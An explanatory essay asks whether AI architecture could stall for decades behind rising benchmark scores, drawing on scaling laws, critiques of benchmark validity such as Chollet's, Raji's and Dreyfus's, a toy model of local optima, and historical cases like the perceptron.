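# Could neural network architecture stall for decades while benchmark scores keep rising?

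## Architectures, benchmarks and the two-part worry

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them slightly, example by example, until the outputs improve. The architecture is the choice, made before training starts, of which operations the network performs and how they connect. An architecture stall is a period in which changes to that design bring only small gains and no new design replaces the old one.

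Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the Transformer, a network design from 2017. Its long use has prompted a two-part worry that network design may have settled into small refinements that could go on for decades, and that rising scores on standard tests may hide this because the tests do not measure progress toward general intelligence. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform a wide range of unfamiliar tasks at about human level, though definitions differ. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, would judge a system by how efficiently it gains new skills. A narrow AI handles a limited range of tasks and has little ability to master others unaided.

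### Three designs

A convolutional network, a design for images, slides a small grid of weights called a filter across a picture and computes how strongly each patch matches the filter's pattern. Because it uses the same filter across the whole picture, the network needs far fewer weights than it would with a separate connection for every pixel, and it can detect the same edge in any position. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, combining edges into shapes and shapes into objects. Convolutional networks replaced the edge and shape detectors that programmers used to write by hand. The economics site Econlib cites this change in support of the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that use ever more computation beat methods that rely on human expertise.

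Long short-term memory (LSTM) dates from 1997 and suits sequences such as sentences. The network reads one item at a time and carries a memory from step to step. Gates, which are learned multipliers between zero and one, set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new item to add and how much to pass on as output. Earlier networks of this recurrent type lost track of anything more than a few steps back because the training signal faded as it passed through the steps. The LSTM's memory gives that signal a path along which it fades much less. LSTMs led language modelling until the Transformer arrived. Their weakness is that they must process words in order, so extra processors do little to speed up a long text.

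The Transformer replaces the LSTM's word-by-word processing with attention. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), attention computes a score against every earlier token, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information at those positions. The five-hundredth word can therefore draw directly on the third. In training, attention runs for all positions at once, which suits modern chips. But doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, so some recent models are hybrids, which mix full attention layers with layers that need less computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the Transformer gave a roughly 77-fold saving in compute over LSTMs at the scales of 2017.

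### What is not architecture

Architecture is one ingredient of a finished system, and arguments about stalls go wrong when people confuse it with the others, such as compute and data. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in FLOPs (single operations on decimal numbers). Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures the company disclosed that December. Data is the material the network trains on, and its mixture also matters. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks some future gains may come from work as routine as deciding how much code to include.

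The training method is the procedure that sets the weights. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token of a text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants at this stage. The harness is the software around the model when it runs. It provides tools, manages memory and sets the number of attempts the model gets. Raschka's rule of thumb is that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

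Pretraining has a natural measure, the prediction error or loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A probability of 0.4 gives a loss of about 0.92. The overall loss is the average across all tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, uses a fixed set of the company's internal code and gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37 per cent, GPT-4 one of 40 per cent, and the newest models one above 45 per cent.

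Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the pattern as a power law in model size, data and compute. In its simplest form, with C for training compute, the scaling law reads:

error = floor + a × C^(−g)

The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, since text is partly unpredictable. The constants a and g come from fitting the curve to measured models. Suppose the floor is 1.9, the value that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses, and g is 0.1, a number picked for illustration. A model with a loss of 2.9 is 1.0 above the floor. Ten times the compute shrinks that gap by about a fifth, which lowers the loss to 2.69, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 2.53. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less, but the improvement is predictable and requires no change to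 the architecture.

A better architecture may lower a, which saves the same factor of compute at every scale, or raise g, in which case the saving grows as models grow. With g at 0.1, a design that lowers a by only 5 per cent is worth about 1.7 times the compute. Researchers call that factor the compute-equivalent gain and usually use it to measure architectural improvements. Nobody knows where the floor lies for real text or code. OpenAI expects apparent progress to slow as loss nears the floor, and larger leaps in ability to accompany each smaller gain. A flattening loss curve is therefore weak evidence of a stall on its own.

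### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A tester runs the model on each task inside a harness, checks the output against an answer key or an automatic test, and reports the share of tasks it got right. The harness can greatly affect the score. WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark, allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found no acceleration in progress on this benchmark, although progress on other measures sped up around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and let models write out their reasoning before answering. It suggests this is because recent training has not focused on such a restricted setting.

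A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI notes that tests from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era had largely reached that point around GPT-4. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies, appear in the training data, so that a high score partly reflects memory. Outsiders can seldom rule out contamination in commercial models, because their training data are secret. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC reasoning puzzles, makes this complaint about the top systems on the ARC leaderboard.

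Even without contamination, a small gain is hard to interpret. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, notes that it may come from the architecture, the number of parameters, the training schedule, random variation, familiarity with the test set, or tuning effort. Researchers who credit the whole gain to the new design have usually not checked the other explanations.

### Three claims

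The two-part worry contains three claims, and they need separate evidence.

- Small steps: architecture is improving only by small refinements.
- Uninformative benchmarks: gains on benchmarks do not show progress toward general intelligence.
- Lost decades: the field could therefore spend decades on a limited design without noticing.

The small-steps claim can be true even if benchmarks track general ability well. Under the scaling law, more compute and data lower the error of an unchanged design, and reinforcement learning adds further ability. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third generation of those puzzles, attributes the rise in benchmark scores after 2017 to more training data and compute alone, with no further change of architecture, until reasoning at the time of use provided another way to raise them.

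In IT之家's account of Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later models o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Measured ability therefore rose substantially from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in how well the underlying model predicted its data. This rise is not evidence of a new architecture, though it does not prove that the architecture stayed the same.

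Benchmarks can also mislead in a field whose designs change all the time. Qiu's own subject, image processing, has adopted convolutional networks, Transformers and several other families in turn, and he argues that researchers keep improving scores on datasets whose artificially degraded pictures differ from what real cameras produce. He distinguishes benchmark progress from progress in method and progress on the actual problem, neither of which follows automatically from higher scores. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly accepts the scaling laws for language models and objects only to inferring general intelligence from higher scores, because current benchmarks do not cover everything it would require. Before the Transformer was introduced, Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, had already recorded the common view that sub-fields of AI were advancing quickly while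 integrated, generally capable systems lagged. He added that good language processing in one system and good perception in another do not show that anyone can combine the two.

The lost-decades claim is the hardest to pin down, and it does not necessarily follow from the other two. Even if both are false, so that new designs bring big savings and the benchmarks are honest, the field might still be working within a limited family of designs, because an honest score measures how far the current approach has come, not what an untried one could do. OpenAI's post concedes that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that researchers missed for years. If both claims are true, the field might still notice that it is stuck, since people who use the models at work will find out what they cannot do, and investors may fund rivals. The worry comes true in full only if the current design is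 limited, a better one exists, and every other warning sign fails too.

### Hanson's version

The economist Robin Hanson stated the problem early and clearly in *AI Architecture*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. AI systems combine hardware, data, an architecture, parameter settings and some hand-written software. Over the last few decades, developers have repeatedly started over with new architectures instead of building on the old ones. Hanson infers that they are searching a space of possible designs and that the search has been worthwhile. He thinks large language models are impressive, but about as impressive as the best new systems of each earlier decade, and he considers it "pretty clear" that more hardware and data alone would not make them generally intelligent. There are many plausible ideas for modifying them, but it is unclear how fast the useful ones will arrive. To estimate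 that, he trusts the past record over anyone's sense that this time is different.

This position rests on a view about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few big advances rather than many small ones. In an older post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that most of the value of innovation generally comes from many small improvements, and that one spectacular result, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, should barely change anyone's estimate of lumpiness. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence of lumpiness, as would citation data in which a few machine learning papers took an unusually large share. In Hanson's view, small steps are normal in a healthy field and can add up to a lot. This counts against the gloomier reading of the small-steps claim, which requires the steps to add up to little.

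His premise now holds only in part. He describes developers who keep starting over with new architectures, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* describes a period in which one design stayed and everything around it grew. The search may have slowed because the Transformer is good, or because scaling it was a safer use of money than looking further. These explanations point to very different futures, and the post does not help to choose between them.

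Meanwhile, benchmark scores have kept rising. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that by March 2026 the best system had scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test designed to resist memorisation, though entrants on a tight compute budget scored only 24 per cent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, estimates from a fitted trend that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI said that a recent model had begun to settle open problems in mathematics.

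Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the faster fall comes from architecture. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and compute investments but doesn't break this down further, and says that AI has already made meaningful design contributions to its latest models. It thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, which would abruptly end a stall. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but grants that the test set is small.

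Some leading researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same period. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, saying that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying that the age of scaling has given way to another age of research. The article notes, however, that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

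### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Researchers can check small steps by re-running published architecture improvements under equal conditions. This exposes gains that came from tuning rather than architecture, but it covers only published ideas. Ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component at a time, can measure how much of past gains came from architecture, compute and data. Most are run at scales far below those of commercial models, though, and the gap between LSTMs and Transformers suggests that a design's advantage can grow with scale. Inspecting released models shows how much the designs in use have changed since 2017, but not whether a bolder change would have worked better, and it misses companies that keep their designs secret.

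Whether benchmarks are informative is partly a conceptual question. Argument can settle what a score would have to measure to count as evidence of general intelligence, but finding out how far a particular test falls short requires audits for contamination, faulty questions and scores that fail to predict anything else. Studies of real work and unfamiliar problems come closest to measuring what people care about, but they are slow and expensive, and the models they examine are often out of date by the time the results appear.

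No evidence can directly test the lost-decades claim yet, because it concerns the future. History can show that a field overlooked a good method for a long time, and roughly why. It cannot reliably show how often this happens, because methods that are still overlooked do not appear in the record. Surveys and forecasts collect what informed people expect, and are about as reliable as those people's past predictions. Respondents may also mean different things by "architecture" and "general intelligence".

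## Arguments that a rising score need not mean progress toward general intelligence

A benchmark score measures how one model performs on one set of questions with one harness. Treating a higher score as progress toward general intelligence requires a further inference, from "this model answers more of these questions" to "this model is closer to learning and doing almost anything". Critics have disputed that inference since the 1960s, mostly by argument rather than experiment, and its defenders have some good replies.

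### What a finite test can stand for

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that some of the field's most prestigious benchmarks lack it. Their title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are a jumble, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

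ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers competed on through the 2010s. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of English text tasks from 2018. Researchers took high scores on these benchmarks as signs of a general ability to see or to understand language. But a general ability covers an open-ended range of situations, while a dataset holds a limited number of examples that particular people picked at a particular time. A dataset could still represent the whole range if its makers had worked from a theory of the ability, as an examiner sets questions on each part of a syllabus.

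The makers of GLUE and ImageNet mostly chose what to include by convenience. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals, which they narrowed down for reasons such as licensing, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. They kept two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on whether one text follows from another. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words designed for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45 per cent of the pictures came from the United States and about 1 per cent each from China and India. A model that does well on GLUE can do its tasks and transfer some of what it learns between them. Raji and colleagues deny that this amounts to understanding language. They explicitly leave general intelligence out of their argument, but if a set of tasks cannot represent language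 ability, it can hardly represent something broader.

Averaging scores across tasks makes matters worse, because the average has no clear meaning when the tasks need different levels of accuracy. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80 per cent accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but anyone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99 per cent.

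Benchmark names hide the gap between a high score and the ability it is taken to show. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) applies to them the phrase "wishful mnemonics", which the AI researcher Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for the habit of labelling part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believing the label. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood. Mitchell's examples include the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset. By 2021 machines had outscored people on several such tests, and headlines announced that computers read better than humans, but many of the tests let a system succeed through shortcuts, statistical patterns in the questions that lead to the right answer without the skill named.

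A finite test can still be useful, as exams are, and a poll of a thousand people can represent a country. But a pollster can draw names at random from something like a list of voters. No list exists of the tasks that make up general ability, so a benchmark can't sample them in the same way.

A better reply comes from human intelligence testing, whose history the logician Yuri Gurevich recounts in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique of Chollet. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying ability, the g-factor, to explain the pattern. If abilities are correlated in this way, an arbitrary test can still be a decent measure of other abilities, and what its scores predict matters more than how its makers chose the questions.

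But the g-factor, the tendency of scores on different mental tests to correlate, is a finding about people. A child who knows many words has usually learned much else too. Developers can train a model on little besides old exam papers, and Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that such training destroys the correlations that make the human tests useful. Whether AI scores correlate anyway has to be measured. The claim that no dataset could represent general ability seems too strong, since it would also rule out much testing of people. It is hard to dispute the narrower claim that the makers of ImageNet and GLUE did not choose their tasks in a way that would justify treating scores as measures of general ability. That claim does not automatically apply to newer benchmarks, whose makers may have chosen better.

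### Skill that developers can buy

In 2019 Chollet raised an objection that would apply even to a perfectly representative test. A system may be good at a task because its programmers built in the necessary knowledge, because it practised on many similar cases, or because it can work out what to do from very little. He regards only the last as intelligence. Developers can supply the other two with enough labour and data, so a high score may reflect the size of the budget. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles Chollet designed, still uses his definition and describes artificial general intelligence as a system that learns as efficiently as humans.

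Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, with allowance for prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising. His formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

I = average over tasks T of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and w is a weight that makes skill levels on different tasks comparable.
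- C is a curriculum, meaning a course of training that brings the system to that level. The sum runs over all such curricula, and p(C) is the probability of each.
- G is generalisation difficulty, between 0 and 1. It is the share of the solution that the best solution to the training examples does not already contain.
- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution present in the system before training.
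- E is experience, the share that the system took from its training data.

Chollet measures "share of the solution" in terms of algorithmic complexity, where a solution's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose two systems both score 80 per cent on the same puzzle test. The developers of system A wrote many of the puzzle rules into it (P = 0.3) and trained it on thousands of near-copies of the test (E = 0.6). Because this training material almost covered the test, G is only 0.1. System B had little built in (P = 0.1) and saw only a handful of examples (E = 0.2), and its G is 0.6. With one task, one curriculum for each system and a weight of 1, A's intelligence on this task is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.09, and B's is 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.3, or 1.6. The two systems would tie on a leaderboard but differ eighteenfold on Chollet's measure.

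Nobody can obtain those inputs for a real system. The shortest program also depends on the programming language. Gurevich shows that the usual defence, that changing the language alters any length by at most a fixed constant, does not keep a ratio stable. If the numerator of G is 1 bit in one language and the denominator is 100 bits, G is 0.01, so the training had nearly solved the task. In a second language, where both programs are a million bits longer, G is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost 1. The measured difficulty has gone from almost nil to almost the maximum, although neither the task nor the training has changed.

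Researchers could agree on one language, but algorithmic complexity would still be uncomputable. No program can calculate it for every case, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin. Gurevich therefore treats the formalism as inspiration. He accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

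The ARC puzzles apply Chollet's idea by giving every entrant the same few examples. They require only knowledge that people have from infancy, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that a raw score roughly measures efficiency. But this design controls only the practice that the test itself provides. Roitblat describes how a developer could get round it by generating huge numbers of grid patterns, paying people to label the rule behind each, and training a model to report the labels, in which case the labellers would have done the abstraction. He offers this as a possibility, without evidence that any developer has done it.

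Chollet's critics can also ask why efficiency should matter if skill gained through extensive training does the job. Efficiency matters most for new problems, such as a new disease or a business that did not exist last year, because there is no past practice to train on. For tasks that recur by the million, it is largely a question of cost. The formula also, oddly, gives no credit for knowing things. An experienced surgeon needs fewer cases than a student to learn a new operation, but her greater prior knowledge (P) cancels out what she saves on experience (E). Most people would say that being able to use what you know is a large part of being intelligent.

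### How chasing the best score can lose a better design

The local-optimum argument holds that research can settle on one architecture when a better one is possible, even if the benchmark is fair. A hiker in fog who only walks uphill will similarly stop on the nearest hilltop, a local optimum, though a mountain may stand across the valley. A new architecture usually starts out badly tuned and loses to a mature rival. If publication and money go to whatever beats the current best score, people abandon the new design before anyone learns how good it could become.

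In the table's made-up example, an old design scores 80 and can never exceed 90, while a new one scores 60 and has a ceiling of 100. A year of work by a full team closes a quarter of the gap between a design's score and its ceiling.

| Year | Old design, fully funded | New design, fully funded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 82.5 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 84.4 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 4 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
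| 10 | 89.4 | 97.7 |

If funders fully fund both designs, the new one takes the lead in the fourth year. If they fund only the current leader, the new design stays at 60, while the old one sets a new record every year but never reaches 90. If they split one team's effort evenly, the new design takes the lead in the eighth year. If the new design gets a tenth of a team and progresses in proportion, it needs about 48 years to pass 90. So decades can be lost even when the better design gets some funding, if it gets too little.

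The example shows the reader each design's ceiling, which a funder would not know. In year 0, a design that starts at 60 and can never pass 85 looks exactly like one that starts at 60 and has a higher ceiling. If only one challenger in twenty has the higher ceiling, and testing each takes a full team four years, finding the good one takes about 80 team-years. Dropping designs that start out weak is then a sensible policy, but it occasionally sacrifices a lot of progress. How much depends on how many good designs exist, which can't be estimated from a toy model.

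There is some evidence that this happens. Raji and colleagues report that chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on deep tree search and minimax, a rule for choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad, and to neglect other problems and approaches. They also quote the computer scientist Lorenza Saitta, who complained in 1995 that benchmark-chasing let researchers publish dull papers on small variations of existing algorithms. The closest real case may be speech recognition, where researchers refined one family of statistical models for decades before neural networks took over.

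But the same authors also say that the deep learning movement would not have been possible without ImageNet. In that case, a public contest helped a neglected approach displace an established one. A leaderboard can end a stall once a new design is good enough to win, but it doesn't help one that is still three years from winning. Researchers can also look past today's scores by training small versions of both designs at several sizes and comparing how fast the error falls. They can then spot early a design that starts behind but improves faster with scale, provided that someone has tuned it properly first.

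### More compute in place of better designs

The most influential reply to worries about architecture is that the field may not need a better one. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, described a pattern he saw repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Later the gains level off and the built-in knowledge starts to obstruct further progress. Then a more general method that uses far more computation produces a breakthrough. He argued that researchers make this mistake because their projects are short, so they plan as if the supply of computation were fixed, even though computation gets exponentially cheaper.

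Sutton's examples include chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Some 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

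On this view, it would not be worrying if the Transformer remained the standard architecture for a long time, because it is a general learner that improves with compute, and critics who demand a cleverer design are repeating the mistake of the chess experts.

The essay gives less support to that conclusion than people often suppose. Sutton warned against building human knowledge of a subject into a system, but he did not say that the learner's design is unimportant. By his own account, modern vision systems still use convolution, which is an architectural idea. People also had to find methods that could use cheap computation. His examples are all single skills, such as chess and speech transcription. They are good evidence that more compute improves particular skills, as Chollet says, but much weaker evidence that it produces generality. Sutton also wanted agents that can make discoveries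 as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, and a critic of language models trained on human writing could say the same.

His history also suggests that a local optimum doesn't last forever, since each field in his account got stuck until cheaper computation got it out. That is only partly reassuring, because the approach that won was always the one that made better use of compute. If the Transformer already makes the best use of compute but has a lower ceiling than another design, cheaper chips would only entrench it.

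### First steps, and problems without a scale

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and a critic of AI from its early decades, attacked the idea of a scale itself. He borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that the first work on machine intelligence put the field on a continuous path to full intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress. Mitchell quotes a comparison Dreyfus took from his brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. She lists later examples, including descriptions of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards something larger. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus added that calling something a first step already assumes a successful last one.

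Dreyfus's analogy of a monkey climbing a tree towards the moon is persuasive because everyone knows that trees stop well short of the moon. But Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, lower than many trees, and it was an early step towards the moon. To tell the rocket from the monkey, an observer would have had to know more than their heights, including how each got up there and whether the method would keep working. A benchmark score is like height in this sense. Given Dreyfus's argument, we can't assume from rising scores that language models are on the path to general intelligence, but they may be.

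Roitblat goes further and denies that there is a gradual scale. He starts from the psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's account of a well-structured problem, which has a known starting position, a fixed set of moves and a definite test for success. Chess is well structured, but protecting Venice from the sea is not, because people must first decide whether to raise the city, build barriers or cut carbon emissions. Roitblat argues that AI succeeds when people turn an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one and leave the last step to the machine. He lists about 17 things that people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the types of layer and the prompt, but only one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of its parameters. He calls the difference "anthropogenic debt".

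One of Roitblat's examples is the mutilated checkerboard. A checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes, each two squares long, cover it exactly. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A computer could try one arrangement after another, but even the whole board can be covered in more than 12 million ways. Or someone might notice that every domino covers one black square and one red. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which dominoes cannot cover. The task is impossible on a board of any size. The failed attempts before this insight brought the solver no closer to the answer. Roitblat argues that general intelligence may be similar, and that progress could look stalled until some discovery, after which the remaining distance may be small.

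If there is no scale, as Roitblat argues, neither rising scores nor a long plateau would show how near general intelligence is. Someone who holds the two-part worry therefore cannot use Roitblat's argument to discount rising scores and still treat a plateau as evidence that general intelligence is far away.

Roitblat's argument also seems to have a gap. He shows that building a general intelligence is an ill-structured problem, but it does not follow that one system cannot be more general than another. Curing cancer is an ill-structured research problem too, and doctors still measure progress by how many patients survive. People differ in how well they frame a new problem, and children get better at it year by year. His more specific predictions are also becoming dated. He wrote in 2025 that current models could report known insights but could not solve insight problems that have no known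 answer. OpenAI's claim about open problems in mathematics counts against that, so far as outsiders can confirm it, though Roitblat could answer that people had still posed the problems. If AI also helped design OpenAI's newest models, as the company says, the list of human contributions is getting shorter.

### Moved goalposts and sheer breadth

Defenders of AI progress have long complained that critics name a task as the mark of real intelligence and then withdraw it when a machine succeeds. Chess is the standard example. Roitblat mentions that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence, whereas the best programs needed only efficient search. Roitblat replies to the complaint that the critics were learning about the test, since they had believed there was only one way to win at chess until a machine won in a different way.

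That is fair for chess but less convincing the tenth time, and at some point the critic has to say in advance what would change their mind. Chollet's position holds up fairly well. His definition has stayed the same since 2019, though the puzzles are in their third version because systems got good at the earlier ones. Roitblat's position is weaker. He holds that no set of benchmarks, however large, could demonstrate general intelligence, so no score could count against his view. He does allow that careful experiments could test whether a competence is general, and describing one would make the dispute easier to settle.

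The other reply is that breadth is generality, so a system that performs well at nearly everything people do would already be general. Simon and Allen Newell took something like this view in the 1950s, when they predicted machines that could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Roitblat quotes their formulation and accepts it as the goal, but he disagrees about how to count problems. A pocket calculator can solve a nearly unlimited number of them, all of one type, so he counts the types of problem a system can solve, including ill-structured ones. By that count, a benchmark suite with hundreds of thousands of exam questions could be quite narrow.

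In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised a deeper objection to the idea that holding a conversation proves intelligence. He imagined a machine that looks up each reply in an enormous stored list, and so converses well while understanding nothing. The objection succeeds logically, but the list would have to be impossibly large, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. A real machine of limited size that can talk sensibly about anything must be doing something more efficient than lookup, and the wider its range, the harder it is to explain by memorised answers. This is the strongest case for the breadth view, but developers choose much of the breadth, so a model that handles a thousand tasks its makers prepared it for may still fail at a new one.

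### How far a pass should shift an opinion

Roitblat argues that inferring general intelligence from test results commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A generally intelligent system would pass the test, but it doesn't follow that a system that passes is generally intelligent. Similarly, he says, missing cookies do not reveal who took them. He is right that the inference is not deductively valid, but scientists often reason from effects to likely causes. If only one child was at home, the missing cookies are evidence that the child took them.

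Passing a test is weaker evidence of general intelligence the more often narrow systems would pass it too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent system would pass a certain test nine times in ten. If a narrow system would pass six times in ten, thanks to leaked questions or shortcuts, then by Bayes' rule a pass should raise the estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), about 14 per cent. If a narrow system would pass only one time in twenty, a pass should raise it to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), about 67 per cent.

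Raji and colleagues, Chollet, Dreyfus and Roitblat give reasons to think that narrow systems can pass tests more often than people assume. This makes it unsafe to infer general intelligence from a score, but a particular system that passes may still have it, just as a student who had the answer key may still know the subject. Papert, an early opponent of Dreyfus, pressed a similar distinction in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), an MIT memo with a section on the empirical and a priori parts of Dreyfus's theses. How often narrow systems pass a particular test is an empirical matter.

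## Historical cases of long stalls and overlooked methods

AI researchers have neglected good methods for decades at a time, often while they had some measure of progress. The best-known cases are the perceptron, convolutional networks, speech recognition, chess, and the recurrent networks that came before the Transformer. In some of these cases, researchers who followed the measure moved away from the better method, while in others the better method reached the top of the rankings almost as soon as anyone could run it.

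### The perceptron after 1969

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 was a neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights. It multiplied each input by its weight, added up the results and output 1 if the total exceeded a threshold. Critics judged it more by what it could compute in principle than by any score. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that it could not do some simple tasks, such as telling whether the number of active inputs is odd.

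With two inputs, this is the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one input is on. If the weights are w1 and w2 and the threshold is t, the total is 0 when both inputs are off. This must not exceed t, so t is zero or more. When one input is on, its weight alone must exceed t, so w1 > t and w2 > t. When both are on, w1 + w2 must not exceed t. But w1 + w2 is more than 2t, which is at least as large as t because t is not negative, so no choice of weights and threshold meets all four conditions.

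A second layer lets a network compute XOR. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert's theorem was correct, but it covered only the kind of network that people then knew how to train. They also judged that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile".

Research on neural networks shrank and did not recover until the late 1980s, while most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, which store knowledge as explicit rules. Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Backpropagation trains a network of many layers by working backwards from the output error to find how much each weight contributed to it. By that dating, a way to train the second layer existed six years before the book appeared,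 though few neural network researchers seem to have known of it.

The book's own effect is disputed. The sociologist Olazaran argues that the official reading of the debate, that neural networks had to be abandoned, was a product of the rise of symbolic AI, whose leaders had gained authority and control over resources. Researchers at the time could interpret the same results in more than one way, and they rewrote the official history once neural networks revived. Papert (1988), who co-wrote the book and so was not neutral, compared the standard story to a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. Money may have mattered more than either side's arguments. A reader's comment on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that early computers saved on expensive silicon by reusing one small arithmetic unit, whereas a parallel network needs many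 units at once. This is only a forum comment, but if it is right, a more favorable book would not have led to working networks much sooner.

### Convolutional networks and the hardware lottery

Researchers described a deep convolutional network in 1982 and trained one with backpropagation in 1989. Hooker notes that deep networks became widely accepted only about three decades after most of their parts were in place. She blames what she calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

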